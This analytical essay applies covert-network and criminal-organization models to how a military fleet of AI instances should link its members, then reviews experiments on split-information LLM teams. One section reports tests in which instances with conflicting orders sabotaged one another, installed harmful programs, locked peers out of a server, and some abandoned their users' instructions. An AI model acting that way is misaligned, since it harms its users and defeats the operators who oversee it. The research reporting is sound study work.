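How closely a covert network should connect its members depends on what the modeller assumes each connection is worth and how much damage it does after an arrest. Most models treat a network as a set of agents joined in pairs by links. Agents without a direct link can still communicate through a chain of links, but a longer chain makes it harder for them to reach each other.

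### A bargain between secrecy and information

*The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2009) treats the choice of a network as a bargain between one negotiator who cares only about keeping the group secret and another who cares only about spreading information quickly. Following the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, they choose the network for which secrecy multiplied by information is largest. A network that scores zero on either measure scores zero overall, so neither negotiator can get everything.

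Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, give the formulas. For a network $g$ with $n$ agents, the information score is

$$I(g) = \frac{n(n-1)}{\sum_{i,j} \ell_{ij}(g)},$$

where $\ell_{ij}$ is the number of steps on the shortest chain from agent $i$ to agent $j$. If every agent has a link to every other, all the distances are 1 and so is $I$. Longer chains bring it down towards 0. The secrecy score is

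$$S(g) = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the chance that $i$ is the agent the enemy exposes, and $u_i$ is the share of the network that stays hidden afterwards.

In the simplest version, the enemy is equally likely to expose any agent, so $\alpha_i = 1/n$. He then discovers each of that agent's $d_i$ links with probability $p$, so $u_i = (n - 1 - p\,d_i)/n$. Lindelauf and his co-authors found that, among connected networks, the best is then either a full network, in which all agents are linked to each other, or a star, in which all the others are linked only to one central agent, the hub.

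The full network scores $(n-1)(1-p)/n$ and the star scores $(n-2p)/2n$, so the two are equal at $p = ½$, whatever the number of agents. With nine agents and $p = ¼$, the full network scores 0.67 and the star 0.47. At $p = ¾$, the full network scores 0.22 and the star 0.42. *Terrorist Network* (2013) shows more generally that no connected network beats the star when $p$ is ½ or more.

For a fleet, $p$ is the chance that someone who reads one instance's context can identify each of the instances it communicates with. If the context includes their names and addresses, $p$ is close to 1, and a star does best in the model. The operator could lower $p$ by routing messages through software that hides the sender.

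In practice, an enemy is more likely to notice a busy agent than a quiet one. Lindelauf and his co-authors also model this case, setting $\alpha_i = (d_i+1)/(2m+n)$, where $m$ is the number of links in the network, and assuming that the enemy discovers every link of the agent he exposes. In a star of nine agents, he then finds the hub 36% of the time and learns about everybody. The table gives the scores of five nine-agent networks under these assumptions.

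| Network of nine agents | Secrecy $S$ | Information $I$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Star | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Four triangles that share one member | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Ring with three shortcuts | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The last network is a ring of agents numbered 1 to 9, with extra links between 2 and 6, 3 and 8, and 5 and 9. No agent has more than three contacts or is more than three steps from any other. It is the best of these five networks, though not necessarily the best possible. Lindelauf and colleagues also found that reinforced rings like this one are optimal, as are wheels, which are rings with a hub. When they scored information by the longest distance between any two agents instead of the average, the best network was close to the windmill shape of the four triangles.

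According to *On heterogeneous covert networks*, the theory explains most aspects of the network behind the 2002 Bali bombings, but some of the bombers' contacts were riskier than others. Chuang and D'Orsogna report that when contacts differ in risk, the best network gives the riskiest pair the fewest connections to everyone else. If instances 12 and 70 had to exchange radio messages within range of enemy receivers, this result would be a reason to keep both away from the rest of the fleet's traffic.

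There are two reasons for caution about these results. Lindelauf and his co-authors considered only connected networks, so their method can't recommend separate cells even when they would work better. They also assumed that the damage stops at the exposed agent's direct contacts, but in Algiers the paratroopers used each prisoner to find the next.

### When one capture leads to another

Gutfraind allows for both possibilities. His networks can be in separate pieces, and captures can spread from one agent to the next. He looks for the network $G$ with the highest fitness,

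$$F(G) = r\,R(G) + (1-r)\,W(G),$$

where $R$ is resilience, $W$ is efficiency, and $r$ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much resilience matters.

Resilience is the share of the other agents who survive:

$$R(G) = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{number of further captures}].$$

The enemy starts by capturing one agent at random. Each captured agent then has one chance to give away each of his contacts, with probability $\tau$. Those contacts are captured and can give away their own contacts in turn, until no new agents are captured.

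Efficiency measures how close the agents are to one another:

$$W(G) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{u} \sum_{v \neq u} \frac{1}{d(u,v)^g}.$$

Here $d(u,v)$ is the number of steps between two agents. If no chain connects them, the pair adds nothing. The exponent $g$ sets how quickly a contact's value falls with distance. At $g=1$, an agent two steps away counts half as much as a direct contact.

For nine agents in a star with $g = 1$, the formula gives the hub a score of 1, because it has eight direct contacts. Each of the others has one direct contact and seven at two steps, and scores $(1 + 3.5)/8 = 0.56$. The star's average is 0.61. In three separate triangles, each agent can reach two of the other eight, which gives 0.25.

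To calculate resilience, suppose that $\tau = ½$ and the enemy captures one member of a triangle. The enemy has a ½ chance of reaching each of the other two directly, and a ⅛ chance of missing that member at first but reaching them through the other. Each is therefore captured with probability ⅝, so on average the enemy captures 1.25 of the network's eight other members, and $R = 0.84$. The table compares the triangles with three other networks.

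| Network of nine agents | $W$ | $R$ if capture spreads half the time | $R$ if it always spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Star | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Three separate triangles | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| No links | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If capture spreads half the time, the fitness of each network depends on $r$ as follows.

| Network of nine agents | $r = ¼$ | $r = ½$ | $r = ¾$ |
|---|---|---|---|
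| Full network | **0.75** | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Star | 0.63 | **0.65** | 0.67 |
| Three separate triangles | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| No links | 0.25 | 0.50 | **0.75** |

Of the four networks, the full network is best when $r$ is below about 0.36, the star is best from there to 0.67, and having no links is best above that. The triangles are never best, because they do better than the star only above about 0.71, where having no links is better than both. Cells of three make sense here only if the operator badly needs resilience and agents can't do the work without communicating.

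If capture always spreads, the star is never better than the full network. Any captured agent gives away the hub and the hub gives away everyone, so the star is equally resilient but less efficient. The full network scores $1-r$, the triangles $0.25 + 0.5r$ and the unlinked agents $r$. All three are equal at $r = ½$. Below that the full network scores highest, and above it the unlinked agents do. Groups of intermediate size never score higher than both, because linking the agents into triangles adds 0.25 to efficiency and takes 0.25 from resilience, and larger groups trade one for the other at the same rate.

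The best network may become denser as capture becomes more likely to spread. Suppose $r = 0.49$, so that resilience matters slightly less than efficiency. If capture never spreads, the full network is perfectly resilient and perfectly efficient. If it spreads half the time, the star scores 0.65 and the full network 0.51, so the group should cut its 36 links to eight. If it always spreads, the full network still scores 0.51 but now beats the triangles, the unlinked agents and the star, so the group should restore all 36 links.

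Gutfraind found the same pattern in simulated networks of 100 agents. With $r$ below ½, which favors efficiency, several of his designs had the fewest links at moderate risk and were dense again at high risk. Once a capture is almost sure to spread, removing some links saves hardly anyone, so a group that cares more about efficiency may as well have all of them. He compares this to the movement for Indian independence, whose organizers chose to work openly although it put participants at risk.

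This advice is sensitive to small changes in $r$ near $r = ½$. In the nine-agent example with certain spread, the full network beats unlinked agents by only 0.51 to 0.49 when $r$ is 0.49, and loses by the same margin when $r$ is 0.51. An operator would have to know $r$ to two decimal places to choose between linking everybody and linking nobody, but the choice would hardly affect the score. The useful result is that at very high risk, linking only some agents can be worse than linking all or none of them.

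Gutfraind could not test every possible network, since even nine agents can be linked in $2^{36}$ ways, or about 69 billion. He compared six designs, including separate groups, rings and random networks, and stars whose hubs were randomly linked to one another generally did best. Two agents in the same star are usually two steps apart, which halves their value to each other at $g=1$. But if $\tau$ is 0.3, a capture spreads across two steps only 9% of the time. He also scored two real networks. The pyramid of the Francs-tireurs et Partisans did best at moderate risk. The network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 did well only when $\tau$ was below about 0.2, and he concludes that stricter security would have defeated it easily.

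The choice of $g$ can matter as much as $r$. A message between AI instances may pass through an intermediary in seconds, so distance might hinder a fleet less than it hinders couriers on foot. With $g = 0.1$, the nine-agent star has an efficiency of 0.95, and at $\tau = ½$ it overtakes the full network when $r$ is only 0.07. A fleet with fast, accurate relays would then have little reason to link every instance to every other. But if the intermediary summarizes what it passes on, details disappear at each step, and a higher $g$ would be more realistic.

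Gutfraind's results also show that Lindelauf's case for the star depends heavily on the damage stopping after one step. If an exposed agent always gives away his contacts, a star of nine agents has a secrecy score of 0.69 in the simplest version of Lindelauf's model and a resilience of 0 in Gutfraind's. The scores differ because Gutfraind's model lets the enemy use what he learns from one prisoner to catch the next before the others react, and Lindelauf's does not.

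### Links that let members punish one another

*How to Organize Crime* (Baccara and Bar-Isaac, 2006) starts from the problem that criminals can't sue a partner who fails to do his share. In its model, each of $N$ members can reveal a piece of information about himself, such as where he lives, to another member. The links between members are these disclosures, not channels for passing messages. A member who reveals his information gives the other member the power to punish him, but if the police catch the other member, they catch him too.

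After deciding whom to tell, the members repeatedly choose whether to contribute to the group. Each contribution is worth $\lambda$ to every member and costs the contributor $c$. Since $\lambda < c < N\lambda$, the group gains from every contribution, but each member would rather leave the work to others. What keeps him contributing is the fear that the others will stop if he does. Let $\delta$ be how much the next round matters to him relative to this one. If everyone else contributes, he will too, provided that

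$$\delta \geq \frac{c-\lambda}{\lambda(N-1)}.$$

If somebody can also punish him at a cost to him of $k$ in each round, the condition becomes easier to meet:

$$\delta \geq \frac{c-\lambda}{\lambda(N-1)+k}.$$

Suppose a group has four members, a contribution is worth 1 to each of them and costs 3, and a punishment costs 1. Members contribute without links if $\delta$ is at least ⅔, and with links if it is at least ½, so links are useful only when $\delta$ is between ½ and ⅔. Members who care more about the future contribute anyway, so links would only expose them to arrest, and members who care less won't contribute even under threat. Baccara and Bar-Isaac point out that, ideally for the group, everybody would cooperate and nobody would know anything about anybody else.

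When links are useful, the best pattern depends on who is likely to be caught. Baccara and Bar-Isaac illustrate this with four agents, A, B, C and D. For simplicity, they assume that the group gains 1 for each agent who reveals himself to someone and loses 2 for each agent the police catch. The police catch A and B with probability ¼ each, and C and D with probability $\beta$ each, where $\beta$ is at least ¼.

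If A reveals himself to B, he runs an extra risk only when the police catch B and would otherwise have missed A. The cost is $2 \times ¼ \times ¾ = ⅜$, which is less than the gain of 1. The same holds for B, so A and B should each reveal themselves to the other. C then has two options:

- If he reveals himself to D, the extra cost is $2\beta(1-\beta)$.
- If he reveals himself to A, the police can reach him by catching either A or B, since each leads to the other. The chance that they catch at least one of the two is $1 - (¾)^2 = 7/16$, so the extra cost is $2 \times \tfrac{7}{16}(1-\beta)$.

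C should therefore choose D if $\beta$ is below 7/16, and likewise for D. With $\beta = 0.3$, revealing himself to D costs C 0.42 and revealing himself to A costs 0.61, so the best organization is two separate pairs. With $\beta = 0.6$, revealing himself to D costs 0.48 and revealing himself to A costs 0.35, so C and D should both reveal themselves to A or B, and A and B form a hub of two.

The hub is linked to the members most likely to be caught, but the links run one way. A knows about C, while C knows nothing about A, so the police learn nothing about the others by catching C. Being known to A also adds less to C's risk than it would to a safer member's, because the police will probably catch C anyway. Baccara and Bar-Isaac prove that the pattern holds for larger groups. If all members are equally at risk, the best organization consists of pairs or has no links at all. If the risks differ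 enough, the safest members should form a hub that knows the most exposed ones, though some members with intermediate risks may do better in pairs.

If watching everybody equally would not stop the group from forming pairs, the police do at least as well by ignoring one member and watching the others equally. The group then has a reason to make the unwatched member its hub, but he may not contribute himself, because nobody has the information needed to punish him.

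Baccara and Bar-Isaac also consider police who notice members through their crimes, so an idle member is never caught. The best organization of four can then be an idle hub who knows the other three. They value it at 3, against ½ for two pairs, but the first figure omits the active members' risk of arrest from working, which the second includes. Including it lowers the hub's value to 1.5, which is still better than the pairs.

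### Attacks over many rounds

In Lindelauf's and Gutfraind's models, the enemy attacks once. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, the police can catch members in every round, but the group chooses its links only at the start. In *The topology of covert conflict*, Nagaraja and Anderson simulated many rounds of conflict over a 400-node network in which most connections ran through a few hubs. In each round, the attacker removed ten nodes, the defender recruited ten replacements, and the remaining nodes could rearrange their links.

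When the attacker removed the nodes with the most links, the network fell apart within about three rounds if the defender connected recruits at random. Replacing each threatened hub with a ring of nodes delayed the collapse to about the twelfth round. Replacing it with a clique, in which every node is linked to every other, kept almost the whole network connected throughout. The attacker did better against cliques by removing the nodes that lay on the most paths between others, which split the network in two after about 14 rounds and left about 200 nodes in the larger piece. Larger cliques held up better, as did cliques in a network whose busy nodes had already handed some of their contacts to deputies.

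In this simulation, the attacker already knows the whole network, so he learns nothing by removing a node, and the defender only has to keep the network connected. Cliques are good at this because their members have many other ways to reach one another. But if the attacker can question his captives, each member of a clique endangers all the rest. Chuang and D'Orsogna cite an estimate that if the authorities detect each link with probability $p$, they will probably detect a clique once it has more than about $1/(2p^2)$ members. That is 50 members when $p$ is 0.1 but only about 12 when it is 0.2.

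An operator who expects the enemy to destroy vehicles therefore has a reason to give each instance many links, while one who expects the enemy to capture vehicles intact and question the instances has a reason to give each one few. In *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020), the leader of a covert organization faces an attack that may either find her or split her network. She should choose a ring if she mainly wants to keep the network connected. If she mainly wants to stay hidden, she should choose a tightly connected core in which each member also has one outside contact, and be one of those contacts herself.

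Real groups don't always behave as if they were solving such problems. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a study of the cells behind attacks in Madrid and at five places in South-East Asia. The cells grew denser as the attacks approached and did little to rearrange themselves for secrecy. One explanation is that groups that feel safe put their effort into preparing to act rather than into their structure. This wouldn't apply to a fleet's operator, who can change which instances may exchange messages by editing a configuration.

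### Trust benefits and task benefits

The models differ in the benefit they attribute to links. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, links build trust, because a member who has revealed himself to another has more reason to do his share. In Lindelauf's and Gutfraind's models, links let members pass on information that others need for their work.

If the instances in a fleet already share a goal, they would contribute without threats, so links have no trust benefit. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's reasoning would then lead to a fleet with no links at all. But links still have a task benefit, because instance 70 can share instance 12's goal and still drive onto the mines if no chain of links connects the two. An operator who applied the theory of criminal organizations directly to AI copies would therefore isolate them too much.

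The trust benefit could return if copies have conflicting instructions. A turned instance is also untrustworthy, but threats won't help, because the enemy who controls it doesn't care whether the fleet punishes it. The others need information about the river, not the instance, to check what it tells them. None of these models includes the value of shared information for catching lies.

The task benefit is also hard to infer from a network's shape. Gutfraind's $W$ treats every pair of agents as equally important, but in real tasks some pairs matter more than others. In the earlier task, all the instances must say whether the number of 1s among their bits is odd. With nine instances, three separate triangles can succeed at most half the time, no better than nine instances with no links. A star can always succeed, because the hub can collect the bits and send back the answer. If each triangle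 only has to answer for its own three bits, the triangles can always succeed too. Their $W$ is 0.25 in both versions of the task, but their coordination cost is ½ in the first and zero in the second. To use Gutfraind's formula as a guide, a fleet's operator would have to replace $W$ with a measure of which instances need which facts.

Resilience also changes meaning. Gutfraind interprets $r$ as the cost of rebuilding the network after a wave of captures. Headquarters can start a new copy of instance 12 on a spare computer in minutes, which suggests a low $r$ and a densely linked fleet. But the enemy keeps whatever he read from the captured copy. The loss is small if that copy held only hour-old drone positions, but severe until Friday has passed if it held the routes of all forty columns for that day. The same fleet would therefore need a different $r$ for each kind of information.

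The probability $\tau$ also differs between physical capture and false reports. The police could catch the next member of a cell because a prisoner told them where to find him. An enemy who reads instance 70's network address in a captured context still has to find its vehicle before he can seize the computer, so physical capture may spread slowly, but he can send a false report to that address immediately. An operator worried about false reports would therefore use a higher $\tau$ than one worried about seized vehicles, and might choose a different network.

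Unlinked agents have perfect resilience in Gutfraind's formula, since a prisoner with no contacts can't betray anyone. But unlinked copies of one model still have the same weights, so whoever captures one can use it to predict what the others will do, as in the example of the four bridges. $R$ would therefore overstate how well isolation protects them.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac's one-way links don't depend on anybody's motives, so they transfer more easily. The drone instances near the front could report to a well-guarded instance in the rear that tells them nothing in return. An enemy who captured instance 12 would find that instance's sightings and orders, but nothing from the other instances. This works as long as the exposed instances only need to report, but instance 70 is also exposed and needs an answer before it reaches the river.

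## Experiments with copies of one model that hold different information

Several groups of researchers have measured how much real AI instances lose when they hold different information, which the models of covert networks don't show. They give one instance a complete problem, divide the same problem among copies of the same model, and compare the results.

In most of these experiments, the copies are allowed to tell one another everything they know. Team theory would then predict no loss in coordination, because two copies could exchange their halves of the information and each solve the whole problem. Any loss must come from how the copies communicate and reason. Compartmentalization also requires forbidding some messages, which would add a further loss that these experiments mostly don't measure.

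### Two copies with half the facts each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two copies of a model each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies had to agree on every move and could talk for up to 50 turns. Nobody told them how to describe the maze. For comparison, a single instance solved the maze alone, once from the full map and once from the two half-maps. The researchers did 100 runs in each setting.

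About half the models solved nearly every maze when they could see the whole maze. About a third did significantly worse when one instance had to work from two half-maps, and almost all did significantly worse when two copies had one half-map each.

In a conversation between two copies of the model Grok 3, the first copy gave cell coordinates as row then column without saying so, and the second read them as column then row. The mistake was hard to notice because the start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same either way. The copies didn't settle on the same convention in this run, though identical weights should help them do so. They had different maps and different roles, and the program sampled their words at random.

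Stronger models began their collaborations more carefully. OpenAI's o3 opened a conversation by setting out a coordinate system, stating its starting position and asking for the cells it could not see. GPT-4.1 mini, which could also solve mazes alone, explained only what its symbols meant. Small distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones, tended to lose the most performance when collaborating instead of working alone. A weak model did much better if a strong one wrote the first few messages for it.

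Mazes might be a special case, so Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the design to 32 kinds of puzzle. They tested 11 models, with 50 runs for each model and puzzle. A program scored every answer between 0 and 1, and the "tax" is the difference between two average scores:

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{one instance, whole problem}} - s_{\text{two copies, half each}}.$$

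The tax can be negative, unlike the coordination cost $L$ from team theory, because it measures models' actual performance. For example, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instances and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro instances did better on some puzzles than a single instance with all the facts.

The table shows the average scores for the three types of puzzle.

| Type of puzzle | One instance, whole problem | One instance, both halves | Two copies, half each |
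|---|---|---|---|
| Routes and grids | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relations, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints, such as timetables | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

On average, pairs scored 28% lower than the single instance, with losses of 44% on routes, 24% on relations and 15% on constraints. An instance that received the two halves separately and combined them itself kept between 93% and 97% of its score (middle column). Between 80% and 86% of the loss appeared only when two copies had to combine the halves by talking to each other.

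To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model check every conversation for four kinds of error, and four experts then rechecked a sample of 100. The copies stated facts that neither had received, failed to ask for facts they lacked, proposed answers without first writing down what both knew, and accepted answers without working them out again. Two-thirds of the failed runs contained at least two of these errors.

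In one run, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped the rows and columns when it described the walls on its half of a street map. Its partner's half contained no walls, so the partner had nothing to compare the list with. The partner never challenged the list, and the pair planned a route around walls that did not exist. Instance 70 would be in the same position as this partner if instance 12 honestly reported mines at the wrong crossing. In another run, a copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew the combined map and marked a cell as a wall, then described a route through that cell as clear. It ended the conversation in the same message, before its partner could check.

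The researchers then added four rules to the copies' instructions. Each copy had to cite the source of every fact, ask its partner a specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute an answer before accepting it. These rules recovered about 38% of the lost performance (95% confidence interval 24% to 52%). They helped most on constraint puzzles and least on routes. The conversations took fewer turns but contained about 40% more text.

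The weakest models lost about half their score when they worked in pairs, while the strongest lost much less. Two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.932, compared with 0.994 for one instance with the whole problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 0.869 and 0.945.

A few tests paired different models, which is relevant to an operator who gives copies different weights. Two copies of the weak GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.352. A pair of GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 averaged 0.706 or 0.756, depending on which model spoke first. Both averages are well below that of two GPT-5 copies, though closer to it than to that of two GPT-4.1 nano copies.

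All of these are puzzles with a single correct solution or a clear score, and no team has more than two members. Sun and colleagues point out that larger groups may behave differently, because they need some way of deciding who speaks when.

### Teams of up to a hundred copies

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested larger teams. They wrote 30 computing problems and divided the data for each among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 copies of a model. The copies could communicate for up to 100 rounds through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. The experiment included 1,620 runs across three models.

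The problems have three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, one copy can collect a partial result from each of the others, as when a team finds the largest number in a list. In the middle group, each copy mainly needs information from its neighbours. In the hardest, any copy may need data from any other, as when the team sorts a list split among its members.

The success rate is the share of copies that submitted the right answer. It averaged 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The table compares teams of GPT-OSS-120B with a single instance of the same model that received all the data.

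| Copies in the team | Easiest: one instance | Easiest: team | Hardest: one instance | Hardest: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| 50 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Pairs had success rates 15% to 49% lower than the single instance's, depending on the difficulty level. For teams of 50, the success rate was 80% lower on the middle level and 100% lower on the hardest.

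The amount of data grows with the team, so the single instance also does badly when it replaces a team of 50. On the hardest problems, the 100% loss at that size is a drop from 27% to zero. The drop is larger in absolute terms with ten copies, from 60% to 9%, so coordination had mostly broken down on these problems well before teams reached 50.

The results also varied greatly between problems at the same level. DeepSeek's copies found the largest number 93% of the time but computed a checksum correctly only 6% of the time. A checksum, like the answer to the earlier task of saying whether the number of 1s is odd, usually comes out wrong if any data is missing. In one run, a hundred copies submitted 12 different checksums. In another, a copy submitted its answer after hearing from only 28 of the hundred.

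Liu and colleagues conclude that the copies often have the facts but fail to combine them. They base this partly on a second score that gives credit for partly correct answers. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek averaged 88% on this score and 62% when only fully correct answers counted. But on these problems the second score gives credit for answers close to the correct one, and a copy that had missed some of the data could also get close.

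The message logs are better evidence. Of the roughly 300 runs that the researchers classified, 86 included a copy that received all the data it needed and still gave a wrong answer. For example, one copy submitted 619 when the answer was 620. Copies submitted too early in 112 runs and disagreed about the answer in 90, and some runs had several of these problems.

In some teams, one copy became a hub that received far more messages than the others. On the hardest problems, teams with a hub never succeeded, while teams without one succeeded 33% of the time. In the network models that favour a star, the hub can handle whatever reaches it, but in the experiment hubs probably received more data than they could process correctly. This doesn't prove that the hubs caused the failures, since teams may have been more likely to form one when they were already doing badly.

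Giving every copy access to all the information did not reliably work best either. DeepSeek did best with broadcasts and worst with shared files, while the other two models did worst with broadcasts. A round of planning before the copies exchanged data by direct message raised DeepSeek's success rate from 12% to 18% on the hardest problems and from 40% to 47% on those of medium difficulty, but hardly changed it on the easiest.

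The study ran each configuration only once and tested only three models, all open-weight and from 2025. Its results don't show how a hundred copies of a stronger model would perform.

### What a short message can leave out

A copy can send its conclusion instead of its evidence. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), for example, each model working on a split maze is told to give a probability for each of the four possible moves. This might appeal to an operator who wants to keep the evidence compartmentalized, since these probabilities reveal less than a map would.

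Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, worked out when such reports are enough. One of their examples is a version of the earlier two-bit task. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, another knows which one the warehouse sent, and they must say whether the two match. If all combinations are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen, so they learn nothing from exchanging these reports.

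Let $U$ be all the agents' evidence and $P$ their probability reports, which we assume to be exact. Let $R^*(\cdot)$ be the lowest average penalty that any forecaster could achieve with that information, where the penalty is $-\log$ of the probability the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. The information that the reports lose is

$$\Delta_P = R^*(P) - R^*(U).$$

For the connectors, a forecaster with the reports can't do better than a 50% forecast, which gives a penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A forecaster with the evidence has no penalty, so $\Delta_P \approx 0.69$. A better model can't reduce this penalty, because the reports don't contain the information.

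The experiments agree with the theory. On a harder version of the connector problem that added capacity and temperature limits, all three models tested got 44 of 60 cases right from probability reports. When the software passed on the underlying specifications, they got all 60 right. In a separate series of nine tests with a Qwen model, the measured loss was always within 0.020 of $\Delta_P$.

In other cases, reporting only probabilities loses nothing. Three agents each had a sensor that was right 70% of the time about the state of a machine, and the sensors' errors were independent. A simple formula combined their reports into exactly the probability that someone with all the readings would calculate. Whether conclusions can replace evidence depends on how the pieces of evidence are related. Three drones that independently see a bridge standing can share just their probabilities, but two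 instances that each know half of a yes-or-no condition have to exchange the facts.

Another test compared asking for information with receiving it unasked. One agent had a manual with 16 or 64 entries and the other had the error code to look up. With a limit of 64 tokens, the agents got all 100 cases right when the second agent first named the code, and 74 when the first had to send as much of the manual as would fit without knowing the code. Asking had no advantage when the software compressed the manual enough to send all of it. Asking also reveals to the other agent what the asker is working on, which is a drawback for an operator with secrets.

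Receiving all the facts did not guarantee a correct answer. With 1,024 entries in compressed form, the Qwen model received the whole table but got 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 right when allowed to reason for longer. The smallest model, from Google's Gemma family, omitted the code in 32 of 50 exchanges. Chu and Shen used small models and artificial tasks, which makes it easier to separate these causes of error but harder to say how often each would matter in practice.

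### Groups that share the misleading facts

A fleet may share some facts and keep others in compartments. Suppose four instances have to choose between a northern and a southern bridge. All four know the same three advantages of the northern bridge, and each also knows one advantage of the southern bridge that the others don't. Each instance therefore knows three advantages of the northern bridge and only one of the southern, although together they know four of the southern.

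Psychologists have studied this situation, which they call a hidden profile, since the 1980s. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups of people in this situation spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everybody had all the information. According to *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026), this pattern holds across 65 studies.

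Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar test on groups of four instances of the same model. Each group discussed a choice between two options, in situations such as hiring someone or buying a property, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 groups for each model. A majority chose the right option in about 85% of the groups of Mythos 5, the most successful model, and in between 17% and 36% of the groups of each other model. A single instance with all the facts was right almost every time.

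In groups, most of the models were right less than half the time, so they would have done better by guessing. Their discussions didn't correct the impression that the shared facts had given them. Anthropic notes that people also fail to mention what only they know, or don't insist on it once the others seem to agree.

An operator could create a hidden profile by accident. If headquarters sends every instance the same briefing and divides the remaining facts among them, the briefing may happen to favour the wrong bridge, and the instances would then quickly agree on a mistake. But these failure rates are probably much higher than a fleet would usually see, because the researchers chose cases in which the shared facts pointed the wrong way. In ordinary work, they will often point the right way.

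An instance that gives more weight to a lone colleague also becomes easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an instance made decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the instance that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a careful reader could eventually catch the liar by comparing them. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

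Of these experiments, this one comes closest to simulating a turned instance, though a script that lies at a fixed rate is much less dangerous than an enemy who chooses which lies to tell. The test also depends on overlapping reports, which strict compartments would remove.

### Copies with conflicting orders

In the experiments so far, the copies have all had the same goal. But instances take their goals partly from their instructions, and an instance that can't see the others' instructions may not know that they conflict with its own. Anthropic tested this by ordering three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, on the same server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The company did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

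With every model, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They used increasingly aggressive methods to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Some runs ended when one instance shut the others out of the server, and some when all but one gave up. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an instance first locked the others out and later reversed this. The instances usually reached a truce after realizing that the others were also following orders. They often apologized in writing, removed the harmful programs they had installed and asked a human to decide. In several runs, the instances instead held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result even though this meant abandoning their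 users' instructions.

The argument that copies make ideal teammates assumes that they share a goal. These copies had identical weights, but their instructions gave them conflicting goals, so they behaved like rivals. An army would not normally give three instances incompatible orders, but compartments make such mistakes harder to notice, because an instance that can't see another's orders can't report that they clash. The instances also had to learn about one another's orders before they could agree on a truce, and a strict need-to-know rule might have kept those orders secret.

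### Copies that all make the same choice

Copies can also get in one another's way because they are too alike. When Anthropic started 30 instances of one model at the same time and asked them to build a computer game together, 18 chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several instances in several runs gave their first story the same title. When Anthropic told a group to work together and asked each instance to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

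A shared name is easy to change, but copies' tendency to make the same choice can cause damage when they compete for something scarce. In another experiment, the instances had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all sent requests at a very high rate, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. If forty supply instances learned that the main road was blocked, they might likewise all choose the same side road and block it too.

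The instances collide because they have the same weights and instructions and start with similar contexts. Anthropic expects instances in ordinary use to vary more, because their contexts will differ. Dividing information might therefore sometimes reduce collisions, but not reliably, and a coordinator could avoid them more simply by assigning each instance its own part of the work.

### Will better models remove the loss?

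The losses in these experiments may come from weaknesses in current models that developers will correct, or they may be an unavoidable result of dividing information.

Several results support the first interpretation. One instance could combine two halves of a puzzle with little loss, so the models had most of the reasoning ability they needed. A few added instructions recovered more than a third of what pairs lost, without retraining. The strongest models lost only 6% to 8% of their score on puzzles where the weakest lost about half, and Mythos 5 did far better than earlier models when facts were scattered across a group. Anthropic writes that nothing in its results suggests that the failures are permanent or that they will correct themselves.

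Stronger models don't do better on every task, however. In *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026), three instances of one model, the "directors", each saw one wall of a structure made of coloured blocks. They had to tell a builder, always GPT-4o mini, how to rebuild it. The researchers tested 15 models as directors on 20 structures, with 20 turns for each. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a progress score of 0.675 out of 1. The small Mistral 7B came second with 0.631, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.285. The commercial models averaged 0.387 and the models with open weights 0.525.

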